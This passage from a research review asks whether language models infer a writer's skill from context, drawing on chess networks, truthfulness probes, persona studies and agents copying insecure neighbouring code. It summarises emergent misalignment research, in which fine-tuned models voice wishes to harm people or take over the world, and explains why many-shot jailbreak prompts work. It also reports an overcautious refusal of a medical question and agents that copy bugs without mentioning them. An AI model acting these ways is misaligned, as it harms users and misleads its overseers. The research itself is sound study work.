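The skill vector helped much more on random boards than on normal ones, which is evidence against it making the network stronger in general. If the vector did that, its effect on random boards would not be evidence of what the network had inferred from the opening. By the Elo formula, the gain on normal boards, from 69.6% to 72.3%, equals about 23 rating points, while the gain on random boards, from 16.7% to 43.2%, equals about 230. The conversion is rough because the formula assumes a level start. The gain on normal boards may be inflated, since Karvonen reported the best settings found.

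Karvonen suggests that the average player in the training data, rated 1,690, was already better than the network, so on a normal board the network was playing about as well as it could and raising its estimate of the players' strength helped little. In this account, a random opening lowered the estimate and the vector restored it. This fits the size of the effect in both settings, and I can't think of a "general improvement" explanation that fits as well without a similar assumption.

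It is less certain what the vector represents. Strong and weak players also reach different positions by turn 25, so the difference between their average activations may partly reflect whether the positions are ordinary or odd. The probe has the same problem, because it had to classify even a bizarre game as "weak" or "strong". Games between strong players from a shuffled starting line-up would help distinguish oddness from weakness, since they are odd but well played.

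Karvonen also didn't compare the skill vector with an unrelated vector of the same size. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* shows why this comparison matters. In a 270-million-parameter chess network, moving the activations along a direction for pinned pieces changed the network's evaluation of the position, but moving them along a nearly perpendicular placebo direction changed it more.

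### Why predicting weak players needn't mean playing weakly

A network that estimates the players are weak can still play better than they do. Suppose ten weak players each find the right move in a position half the time, and otherwise each makes a different mistake. The right move then has a probability of 50% and each mistake 5%. A model that samples from these probabilities errs half the time, as the players do, but one that always picks the most likely move never errs. If all ten players made the same mistake 60% of the time, the model that picks the most likely move would always make that mistake.

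Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found this effect in real games. They trained one network on games by players rated up to 1000 and another on games by players rated up to 1300. At a temperature close to zero, both played at about 1500. A network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players. Zhang and colleagues also proved that an idealised predictor that weights all its sources equally can't beat the best source when sampled at the normal temperature.

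The example suggests that when a model continues flawed code at low temperature, estimating that the writer is weak would do the most harm where weak writers tend to make the same mistake. Off-by-one errors are a plausible case. Unusual mistakes would mostly not appear, because few weak writers make any one of them.

### Weak play with the knowledge intact

Karvonen's result doesn't show whether a network that plays like a weak player fails to detect a threat or detects it and plays the weak move anyway. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Maia-2, a network trained to predict human moves, including their mistakes. Maia-2 receives the players' rating as an input, in 11 bands from below 1100 to 2000 and above, so the team could change the rating while keeping the position and the weights fixed. They collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blundered at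 the lowest rating but found the best move at higher ones.

They first trained probes for 172 facts about the board, such as whether the opponent attacks a piece on a given square with more pieces than defend it. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, and each one's accuracy varied by about half a percentage point across ratings. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate at the lowest. So the network represented the threats at every rating, including those at which its moves did not respond to them.

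Then the team retrained only the output layer, which turns the final activations into a choice of move and holds 8.2% of the parameters. They trained a separate one for each of the 71 facts with enough suitable positions. In the lowest band, below 1200, best-move accuracy on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Accuracy still reached 80.0% when they trained the layer only on activations from the highest rating. Because the rest of the network was frozen, the information needed for the better moves must already have been in the low-rating activations.

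The 14.4% is low partly because the team selected positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at the lowest rating. The team also trained and tested each new output layer on positions where the best move dealt with one known kind of threat, which gave the layer a strong hint. When applied to other kinds of threat, the new layers did worse on average than the original in all but the lowest band. The experiment therefore shows that a layer trained on one kind of threat could find the good move from the low-rating activations, but it doesn't show that the network itself had found the move.

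A second intervention, without such retraining, amplified internal features linked to the relevant threat. This raised accuracy in the lowest band to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for randomly chosen features. Karvonen's experiment lacked this kind of control.

Stronger play may also need more computation. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) ablated each of the 128 attention heads of Maia-3, a successor to Maia-2 that also takes the rating as an input, at ratings from 700 to 2500. As the rating rose, the heads that mattered most for a move lay deeper in the network. For knight forks, in which a knight attacks king and queen at once, their average depth increased by 0.88 layers in the eight-layer network. Two late heads contributed four to eight times as much at the top rating as at the bottom, while one early head contributed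 about the same throughout. This is compatible with the Maia-2 result, because a network can detect a simple threat at every rating but make less use of it at low ones. However, Jiao and colleagues tested Maia-2 only on facts visible on the current board, not on planning several moves ahead.

The Maia-2 and Maia-3 studies don't show that a model infers skill, because their networks learn how a player of a given rating would continue and users supply the rating. Only Karvonen's network had to estimate the players' strength from the moves, and it learned to do so because that made the next character easier to predict. The Maia-2 study offers a plausible account of how a network could use such an estimate, if the two kinds of network work alike, which nobody has tested.

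### From chess to prose and code

For text, Karvonen's result mainly shows that a model could learn to infer a writer's skill. Next-token training alone was enough for a network far smaller than any modern language model to form an estimate of skill that affects its output, which meets two of the four requirements for author inference. The result also shows that a model that produces poor output after a poor prompt may still be capable of better. This applies to language models too, whatever causes their poor output.

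Other features of chess make the estimate unusually easy to learn. In a given position, players' moves differ mainly because of skill, whereas writers also differ in purpose, subject, audience and mood. A player's strength rarely changes much within a game, but a file of code may have several authors of different skill. Chess sites usually pair players of similar strength, so bad moves by one player are evidence about the other, whereas a user's carelessness is much less reliable evidence about the assistant's.

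A chess record also can't contain a request, since players don't make 20 random opening moves to ask their opponents to play badly. Karvonen's network had no training as an assistant either.

The largest gap in this evidence is that a chess network knows only chess. Its skill vector affects many kinds of chess mistake, which a single learned association between one sign and one error could not do. But the vector can't show whether bad chess would make the same model expect bad arithmetic. Testing whether a skill vector from one domain works in another requires models that know both.

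## Whether text models carry a general estimate of a writer's reliability

Language models can write about many subjects, so researchers can test whether evidence about a writer in one subject changes a model's predictions in another. Most of this work concerns truthfulness, which overlaps with skill. Someone who repeats popular myths about medicine and the weather is unreliable in much the way a careless programmer is. But people also lie, and expecting lies is different from expecting mistakes.

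### The truthful-persona hypothesis

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why a model trained on a mixture of true and false text seems to distinguish the two internally. They built on Andreas's view that models imitate particular writers, and grouped writers into clusters they call personas. Sources that tend to be truthful, such as encyclopedias and health agencies, form one persona because their texts share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. The team hypothesizes that a model infers the persona from the context and continues accordingly, and that it can do so only if truthful sources in the training text share features.

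They tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-trained model, using TruthfulQA, the set of commonly misanswered questions on which the "Professor Smith" prompt had helped. Alpaca answered each question, and another model judged whether the answer was truthful. The team then trained linear probes to predict that judgment from Alpaca's activations on the question, before it began to answer. The best probe, at layer 17, reached an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 65%.

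The best probes predicted correctly about 70% of the time whether Alpaca's answers were truthful, which is only a little better than chance. Alpaca gave untruthful answers to about 61% of the questions in a related test, so always guessing "untruthful" would be right about that often. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the probe picked up the style of the question or a false presupposition in it. For example, asking why lightning never strikes the same place twice assumes that a myth is true. The probe beat chance in all but one of the six largest topic categories, so it was not merely learning which topics Alpaca is bad at. But it could have been detecting trick questions, which a model can do without estimating anything about who asked them.

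The effect was much larger in the fine-tuning experiment. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, specialised dataset. The team fine-tuned Alpaca on either true or false answers to 80% of the questions, then tested it on the other 164, which had no factual connection to the first group. As controls, they fine-tuned it on the same number of ordinary questions from TriviaQA (trivia) and MS MARCO (web searches). They also tested every version on 83 questions from a separate collection of misconceptions. The figures are percentages of truthful answers.

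| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, model as judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Neither control improved truthfulness, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain. Truthfulness also rose on whole categories of questions the team had kept out of the training data, and training on 20% of the questions worked as well as training on 80%. The small number of questions needed suggests that fine-tuning drew on something the model already had.

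The last column is less encouraging. Its margin of error is about ten points either way, so the gain from true answers could be zero, while the loss from false answers is clear. One likely reason is a shortcut that Joshi and colleagues point out. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false presupposition, and "no" is often the right answer. A model that had learned to contradict the question would look truthful on TruthfulQA and gain little elsewhere. The team concluded only that features separating truthful from untruthful sources exist, and accepted that these features might be superficial.

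### An arithmetic world with known writers

Joshi and colleagues tested the second half of the hypothesis, that sources must share features, on training data whose writers they controlled. They invented arithmetic operators and gave each one a true and a false meaning. If an operator's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction, then 3 op 2 is 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. Each equation began with the name of the agent who wrote it. Truthful agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents used it at most 20% of the time. The researchers trained a small four-layer network to predict the equations.

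The team compared two setups. In the first, two agents were truthful about every operator and two about none. In the second, each agent was truthful about its own separate set of operators, so the data still contained true equations but no agent was reliable in general. The team trained probes on half the operators to predict whether the network's answer would be true, then tested them on the other half. The probes did better in the setup with generally reliable agents, and their results varied more in the other.

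A second experiment tested how the network interpreted an operator it had never seen a particular agent use. Where reliability was general, the network gave the operator its true meaning if the agent had been truthful about three other operators, and its false meaning if the agent had been untruthful about them. Where reliability was not general, the network gave the operator its false meaning even for the most truthful new agent, because the agent most similar to that one used the false meaning.

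This result is useful for author inference because it identifies when a network should learn a competence estimate that applies across topics. The training text must contain people whose unreliability extends across subjects, so that those who make errors in history are also more likely to make errors in arithmetic. It is not enough that programmers who make one kind of mistake also make others.

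Probes on the last layer also recovered the true answer in 92–100% of cases and the false one in 79–96%, whichever agent was writing, compared with 24–48% for the answer to an unrelated operation. The network had apparently computed both answers and then output the one that matched the agent. This fits the chess evidence that a network can play weakly while keeping the information it needs to play well.

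The toy world is easier than real text in several ways, as the team acknowledges. The text names the agent, so the network needn't infer who is writing. Truthful agents agree about nearly everything, and true and false answers are equally hard to compute. The last assumption is especially unrealistic for skill, since correct code is usually harder to write than buggy code.

### Truth directions in later models

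Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, reduced the idea to a single bit. They suppose only that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. Each of their training sequences contained two unrelated facts, either both true (with probability $\rho$) or both random. A network that can tell from the first fact which kind of sequence it is reading predicts the second fact better. With many possible answers, the saving in prediction error is

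$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits, which is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and 0.08 when 99% are. Most of their experiments used 99%. The networks memorised the facts first and only later learned to separate true sequences from false ones.

In a simplified version of the network, a false first fact made the network less confident about the second. It gave the right answer no more weight than the wrong answer that would have been right for the first fact. The team also reports that false statements in a prompt bias the later predictions of pretrained language models. This is closer to prompt-matched quality than anything in the fine-tuning experiments, because the prompt alone causes the bias. But the simplified network separated true from false even when all its training sequences were true. Sensitivity to false context may therefore be partly a by-product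 of how networks look up facts, and that part would not depend on unreliable writers in the training text.

Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles as evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text. Annotators had labelled each event in the articles as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. Two events from the same article were both labelled as certain not to have happened about twice as often as chance would predict (0.09% of pairs against 0.044%). This is weak evidence, because an event also gets that label when an article correctly reports that it did not happen.

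In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied how general the truth signal is in a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained probes on true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but did little better than chance when the model gave up its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. One probe trained on all the datasets together worked on every one of them, so a general direction exists alongside narrower ones that work in only some areas.

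When Ying and colleagues then steered the model, directions specific to one area raised its confidence in correct answers, but the general direction made performance slightly worse. A competence estimate has to be general and also affect the output, and the most general signal seemed to have the least effect. The model may use a different general direction from the one they found, so this doesn't rule out such an estimate. But it does mean that a probe that works on every topic is poor evidence for one.

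### A direction for expertise

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, studied skill more directly. They wrote one set of sentences where a user sounds like an expert ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and another where the user sounds like a beginner ("I'm just starting to learn about this topic"). The expertise vector is the average difference between the model's activations on the two sets. Karvonen made the chess skill vector the same way.

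One test of what the vector tracks paired career questions with a line giving the user's profession. For nearly all of the 20 professions, the activations lay further in the expert direction when the profession matched the question than when it didn't. They also shifted with details that aren't evidence of skill. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, they lay further in that direction for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users, though stating a profession generally reduced such gaps.

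Steering towards the expert end made the models' answers harder to read, and steering the other way made them easier. The readability measure averages two formulas based on sentence length, syllables per word and the share of uncommon words. In a second task, the models read 111 CVs for an IT job and decided whether to hire each candidate. The figures are the percentages of candidates hired.

| Model | Steered towards expert | No steering | Steered towards novice |
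|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 74.6 | 49.6 | 24.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.4 | 78.4 | 52.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.9 | 95.3 | 41.2 |

A vector built from what users say about themselves also changed decisions about job candidates, which suggests that it represents expertise in general, not just the user's. But in Llama-3-8B, the candidates the model rejected often scored higher on the expertise vector than those it accepted. The main results also don't include a comparison with an unrelated vector of the same size.

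The vector represents the person the model is talking to or about, not the assistant writing the answer. Fuentes and Mueller did not measure correctness, so their results fit a competent assistant that simplifies its language for beginners at least as well as a model that gives beginners worse answers. All the prompts state the user's level outright, and a model might respond to that without being able to infer skill from bad code.

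What users say about themselves can affect whether a model answers correctly, but the known effects don't look like imitation. *Who's Asking?* (2025) examined 2,000 cases in which adding an unsuitable persona to a factual question changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model claimed not to know something it had answered without the persona. One model refused a retiree's question about Parkinson's disease because it treated the question as a request for medical advice. In such cases the model withholds an answer it could give because it is overcautious about its reader.

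### The persona selection model

Evidence about the assistant's own character comes mainly from fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues treat it in their persona selection model, which applies the Bayesian idea to training. Pretraining gives a model a distribution over characters that the Assistant might be. Each training example, a request $x$ with a reply $y$, then shifts that distribution towards the characters who would have replied that way:

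$$P(a \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, a)\,P(a).$$

The main evidence is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues found by fine-tuning a model on replies that slip security holes into code. Afterwards, the model expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. The effect went away when the training prompts asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain both results by what the reply implies about the assistant. Suppose a malicious assistant puts a hole in half its programs and a helpful one in 1%. An insecure reply to an ordinary request then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50. If the request was for insecure code, both assistants would comply, so the same code would barely change the odds.

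A similar pattern appeared without any bad behaviour. A model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, and said that the United States had 38 states. Copying seems unlikely to explain this, since the training examples were about birds.

Marks and colleagues suggest that insecure code implies a malicious, subversive or sarcastic character. They don't list an honest programmer who knows little about security, which is the character that matters for weak prompts. This may be because of the training data. An unskilled programmer would get some of the 6,000 examples right, so a dataset in which nearly every program is insecure suggests that someone wrote them that way on purpose. A real user's weak prompt mixes good and bad work, which suggests carelessness. If this reasoning is correct, emergent misalignment shows that models can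 infer a general trait from narrow evidence, but the trait is not the one at issue here.

Experiments that train models on wrong answers come somewhat closer to testing this. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, car maintenance and maths. Training on each area produced significant broad misalignment, slightly more when the errors were subtle than when they were obvious. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models on one area in the voice of a character that makes things up, and the models then confidently made things up in other areas too. This trait spread more strongly than an "evil" one. Confident fabrication is a kind of unreliability, and its spread is probably the best evidence from fine-tuning that something like a competence estimate could exist, although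 inventing facts is different from trying to get them right and failing.

Causal evidence also suggests that fine-tuning draws on characters the model already has. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a small set of directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that represent persona before any fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model's activations produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the intervention may have prevented misalignment only by stopping the model from learning from the training.

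### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) object in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the persona account makes the spread look more mysterious and general than it is. They propose that fine-tuning affects a new request according to how similar it is to the training data. To measure similarity, they averaged the original model's activations over the fine-tuning prompts and calculated how far each of 822 real chatbot requests was from that average. They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 score how harmful its answers were.

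Answers were less harmful when requests were further from the training data. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. The −0.73 figure somewhat overstates the strength of the relationship, because the team averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 requests and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. But the pattern held across many layers.

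Other results also suggest that the details of the data matter. Rewriting the data in another format, such as turning medical advice into code or insecure code into advice, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%. Misalignment directions also failed to transfer between models. Ablating a model's own misalignment direction reduced its harmful answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but ablating the direction from a model trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%. Adding random tokens to the end of a question could change the average harm score by 50 points or more, which is hard to explain if the model is inferring what kind of character it is playing.

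These results count against a single evil character that takes over everywhere, but Marks and colleagues don't claim that. They think the context of each conversation also affects which character the model plays, so a request that resembles the training data could bring back the character learned there. They attribute the effects of meaningless strings to the model playing the character badly. These answers are reasonable, but they let the persona account fit almost any pattern of spread, whereas Li and colleagues' account would be wrong if distance made no difference.

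Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far a trait spreads from one subject to another. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject, varying the settings, and recorded how often the trait appeared there ($p_{\text{in}}$) and in a different subject ($p_{\text{out}}$). The two rates followed

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

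where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. If $\alpha$ were −1 and $\beta$ 0.5, for instance, a rate of 50% in the training subject would go with 16% in the other, and 84% with 31%. Each pair of subjects had its own line, and the five models mostly shared it.

Sycophancy was about as common in new subjects as in the training subject, as expected of a general character trait. Unsafe advice spread only partly to new subjects, and restricting fine-tuning to the last three layers of the network reduced the spread. So neither account is right for every trait, and experiments would have to show whether incompetence behaves more like sycophancy or unsafe advice.

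### Fine-tuning and single prompts

These fine-tuning results can't settle why a model matches the quality of a weak prompt. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights over thousands of examples, and the change persists into every later conversation, whereas a weak prompt is perhaps a few hundred words long and doesn't change the weights. The fine-tuning examples are also the assistant's own replies, while the flaws in a weak prompt are often in the user's writing.

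Marks and colleagues treat a prompt as further evidence about the Assistant. For example, they explain that attacks which fill a prompt with examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests work because the examples are overwhelming evidence that this assistant obeys. But they consider it somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning amounts to conditioning on evidence, because fine-tuned models also do things that a pure predictor would not.

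Some internal measurements support the connection. In Anthropic's *Persona Vectors*, the activity of directions for evil, sycophancy and fabrication in the model's activations before it began its reply predicted which character it would adopt. System prompts (standing instructions given before a conversation) moved the model along these directions, and training could shift its character too. However, the system prompts openly encouraged or discouraged each trait, so the model did not need to infer anything from anyone's mistakes.

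Two of the studies above also include tests that changed only the prompt. Joshi and colleagues found that 20 true question-and-answer pairs in the prompt raised truthfulness substantially, but ten did not. The pairs came from TruthfulQA, so they could also have taught the model to say "no". Li and colleagues put eight harmful answers in the prompt and got an average harm score of 17 out of 100 on 2,000 ordinary requests, compared with 28 after fine-tuning on insecure code and 50 after an instruction to be evil. They give no average for the unmodified models, so it is unclear how much the eight answers contributed.

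With the eight answers, harm did not decrease as requests got further from the insecure code. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning is different from adopting a persona. But those models had never seen the insecure code, so there was no reason to expect distance from it to matter. Harm may have decreased with distance from the eight answers, though the team did not measure this.

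## Flawed code and past mistakes in the context of current models

A coding agent working in a badly written project has only the text it reads there, so it resembles a model given a weak draft more closely than a fine-tuned model does. In the most informative experiment with current agents, Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave agents the same programming task in versions of a project that differed only in how secure the existing code was.

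### Secure and insecure neighbours

The team took 24 applications from an existing benchmark and asked for each one in four programming frameworks, for a total of 96 tasks. Each task gave the agent a description of a web backend (the part of a web service that runs on the server) and a folder to write it in. Other folders held up to five finished applications. The new application didn't depend on them, and the default prompt didn't mention them.

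Every finished application had a secure version and an insecure one that lacked patches against some of seven classes of vulnerability. The seven classes include SQL injection, in which an attacker puts database commands into an input field, and path traversal, in which an attacker requests files outside the permitted folder. Both versions passed all functional tests. An agent's attempt counted as a success only if it passed the functional tests and resisted all of the researchers' attacks.

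GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol attempted these tasks. On average, their success rate was 3.4 percentage points lower when they wrote the application next to insecure code than when they wrote it in an otherwise empty project. The drop ranged from 2.1 points for Opus 5 to 4.5 for GLM 5.3. Secure neighbouring code raised the success rate by 4.4 points on average, and by 9.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

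These effects are small. Each agent made 288 attempts per condition. If about half of the attempts succeed, the difference between two independent sets of that size has a standard error of about four percentage points. Using the same tasks in both conditions makes the comparison more precise, but the decline for any single agent could still be chance. The agreement among all three agents is better evidence of a real decline.

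The effect was much larger in real software. For 20 more pairs of tasks, the researchers removed the code around a known memory-safety bug (one that lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't) from one of five C and C++ projects, such as the video library FFmpeg. The agent had to replace the missing code using a description that didn't mention the danger. The two tasks in each pair differed in whether similar code elsewhere in the project included the relevant safety check. The researchers then built the project and ran it on an input known to trigger the original bug.

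All five models in this test, which added Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote secure code much less often when the similar code was insecure. Their success rates were 25 to 49 percentage points lower, 35.4 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 91% in the secure version and 42% in the insecure one. In a task from OpenSC, a smart-card library, GPT-5.6 Sol read a neighbouring file and included or omitted a bounds check depending on whether that file had one.

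The 35.4 points combine the help from secure examples with the harm from insecure ones, because the surrounding code can't be removed from a C project to get a baseline. The study also used only bugs for which similar code existed elsewhere. Only 253 of 804 candidates met that condition, so the average doesn't apply to code without a similar example to follow.

So large a gap is hard to explain by an agent's judgement of the programmers, because the two versions of each project differed only at the similar sites and the rest of the evidence about the programmers was the same. However, an agent reads only part of a project, and the altered code may have been much of what it read.

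Instructions changed how much the agents relied on existing code. When GLM 5.3 was told to follow the project's structure and style, its loss from insecure neighbours doubled to 9.0 points. Telling agents not to bring in bugs from existing code reduced the harm from insecure neighbours, but it also reduced the benefit from secure ones. The agents seem to have followed all existing code less closely, whereas an agent judging quality should have discounted only the insecure code.

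### Insecure code that doesn't apply to the task

Some of the neighbouring applications' flaws may not be possible in the new one. An application without a database, for instance, can't have an SQL injection hole. Author inference predicts that neighbours with such holes would still make the new application less secure in other ways, because a developer who leaves SQL injection holes in several applications probably protects passwords badly too.

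Sun and colleagues tested this by choosing neighbours whose vulnerability classes didn't overlap with those of the new application. They made all of the neighbours' classes secure or all of them insecure, and told the agents to follow the existing style, an instruction that had previously strengthened the neighbours' influence. The changes in security were small and went in different directions for different agents, and insecure neighbours caused no consistent decline. Neighbours with applicable flaws had made every agent's code somewhat less secure, even without the style instruction.

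A second analysis looked at one class of vulnerability at a time. When the neighbours were insecure in that class, new applications were more often insecure in it too, with the largest increases for poorly protected credentials, path traversal and cross-site scripting (in which an attacker plants a script in a page that other people open). When the neighbours were insecure in a different class, the changes were again small and inconsistent. This second comparison is a weaker test of author inference, because the neighbours handled the measured class securely and so gave the model secure code to copy.

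These results suggest that models copy from a template rather than form a general judgement of the writer. They are also evidence against a version of the surface account in which any insecure code makes any other security flaw more likely.

The null result doesn't rule out a small general effect, partly because the agents had less insecure code to react to. SQL injection was possible in 19 of the 24 applications, so each of those 19 could draw its non-overlapping neighbours only from the other five. Removing the remaining overlaps leaves one to four neighbours, most with only one or two possible kinds of flaw. In the main test, agents usually saw five neighbours with about three kinds each, and the team found that five neighbours had a larger effect than one. Some of the difference between applicable and inapplicable flaws may therefore come from the number of flaws. If competence had a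 third of the effect of copying, the decline would be one to three points, which a test of this size could easily miss.

A large effect is harder to reconcile with the data. In the example of the two kinds of programmer, a single buggy function raised the probability that the programmer was weak from 0.20 to 0.56. If a model updated its predictions about its own next program that quickly, it should have reacted to even one or two insecure applications.

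But the agents had good reason not to draw them. They all run on assistant models, which strongly expect the assistant to be competent, and the neighbouring applications are clearly someone else's work. Neither is true of a base model continuing a single file. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how a base model would respond, or how an assistant would respond to its own earlier mistakes.

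Security is also only one kind of quality, and insecure code can work perfectly. The neighbouring code in this study passed all its functional tests, so it looks like the work of able programmers who neglected security. Code with failing tests, muddled names and off-by-one errors would be stronger evidence of a weak programmer. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether such code makes an agent's own code less correct.

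### Flaws that the agents could recognise

The agents could recognize most of the bugs they had copied, so ignorance doesn't explain most of these mistakes. The team took attempts by GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra that had reproduced the target bug in the C and C++ projects, and asked the agent to review its own code for bugs. The agents identified the specific bug in 69.9% of cases on average, from 64.2% for Opus 5.5 to 75.8% for Astra. Generic warnings and reports of other bugs didn't count.

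In a separate copy of the same conversation, the researchers asked the agent why it had written the code that way. On average, 76.5% of the explanations pointed to a similarly vulnerable place elsewhere, and the share was about the same for all three agents. This agrees with the experiment, in which changing that other code changed the result.

The agents rarely volunteered a warning. In their final messages, Opus 5.5 mentioned the target bug in 11.8% of its vulnerable attempts and Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three models never did.

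A model that can find a bug when asked may have matched the quality of a weak prompt either by copying a template without checking it or by imitating a weak programmer. Imitation need not remove the ability to spot the flaw, just as the chess network Maia-2 kept the information it needed for good moves while playing at a low rating.

### One bad example in a controlled context

An agent chooses what to read, so its context varies from run to run. Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) controlled the context in *A.S.E 2.0*. They built 145 tasks from recorded vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects and seven programming languages. The model received a file with the vulnerable region cut out, a description of what the region should do, and a selection of other code from the project. The team ran functional tests and then a working attack on the completed code, and counted how often it was correct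 but exploitable.

In 74 of the tasks, the project also contained an insecure exemplar, meaning code that handles the same untrusted input without a guard and is vulnerable to the same kind of attack. Adding one exemplar to a context that already included the project's safeguard raised the share of correct but exploitable code by 6.3 points. Irrelevant code of the same length in the same place raised it by 0.6 points, and 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code raised it by at most 0.9.

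The control rules out length and position as causes, but it doesn't separate copying from author inference, because the irrelevant code wasn't insecure and the exemplars always applied to the task. When the team added security code from a different project, the share of secure results rose only from 12.6% to 12.9%. If careful code had led the models to expect a careful programmer, the increase might have been larger, although code from another project is weak evidence about this project's authors.

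Imitation accounts for a minority of the insecure code in this study. Yu and colleagues sorted 21,945 correct but exploitable results by likely cause, allowing more than one cause for each. About 19% closely resembled an insecure exemplar in the context, though the automatic label for this was right only 72% of the time. For 44%, a likely cause was that the context lacked a safeguard the model needed.

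Models can also follow an incomplete flawed template. In *Comment Traps* (2025), Huang, Zhou and colleagues cut 1,000 flawed pieces of code out of Python files from popular GitHub projects. They put each piece back as a comment near the gap and asked two coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, to fill the gap. The assistants ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models. They produced more defects when the commented-out code was flawed than when it was random or absent.

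The assistants still completed the flaw when the second half of the commented-out code was deleted, so they weren't only copying characters. Marking the comment as vulnerable had little effect, and an explicit instruction to ignore it cut defects by at most 21.84%. The marker's small effect is hard to explain by author inference, since a programmer who disables code and labels it vulnerable seems unlikely to write it again.

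Of the 1,000 flaws, 207 were security vulnerabilities and 340 affected how easy the code is to maintain, so the effect isn't confined to security. But each comment contained the flawed solution to the same gap that the assistant had to fill. Huang and colleagues checked whether that flaw returned, so their results can't show whether the comment made unrelated flaws more likely.

### Mistakes repeated in a conversation

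A flawed context can also be a chat that already contains wrong answers. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers into conversations with ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one setup, the user suggested a wrong answer along with the question. In the other, the user asked a question and the assistant answered it wrongly, and this exchange repeated up to ten times before the user asked the same question again. The user never said that the answer was wrong.

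For the three larger models, accuracy fell by an average of 38% on questions about shapes in space and 40% on programming problems. The programming test used problems that each model had already failed once, so it measured recovery on hard problems. In both tests, the planted mistake was usually the model's most common wrong answer.

The seven smaller models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions, where the planted mistake was a wrong option picked at random. Three of these models were tested with different numbers of repeated mistakes on six sets of questions. One earlier mistake lowered their average performance by 10–42%, and five lowered it by 24–62%.

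Nam and colleagues also measured what percentage of wrong answers to difficult four-option science questions matched the planted wrong answer. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options, 33% would match.

| Model | After 2 mistakes | After 5 mistakes | After 10 mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 45.4 | 93.7 | 98.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.9 | 90.0 | 99.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.4 | 65.2 | 75.3 |
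| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 | 82.7 | 90.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.5 | 79.8 | 89.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.3 | 71.7 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.5 | 90.5 | 93.8 |

As the models became less accurate, they settled on one particular wrong answer. A model's performance when given the question alone barely predicted its performance after the planted mistakes.

Models can also repeat correct code from earlier in the text, so the tendency doesn't depend on that text being bad. The researchers took five programming problems and planted a correct but unusual solution to each. One problem asks whether a single swap can put three letters in order, and the planted solution simply listed the answer for every possible arrangement. After seeing a planted solution five times, Sonnet 4.6 wrote the same program in all 50 attempts on three of the five problems. Without the planted solutions, it had written 13, 3 and 27 different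 programs for those problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept most of its variety, so the tendency isn't equally strong in every model.

The wrong answers look at first like a case of author inference, in which an assistant that keeps failing leads the model to predict more failure. But asking the same question again can't reveal such an inference. Suppose that any assistant, good or bad, sticks to its earlier answer with probability $r$ when the question hasn't changed. The mixture formula then gives

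$$P(\text{same answer} \mid C) = \sum_w r\,P(w \mid C) = r,$$

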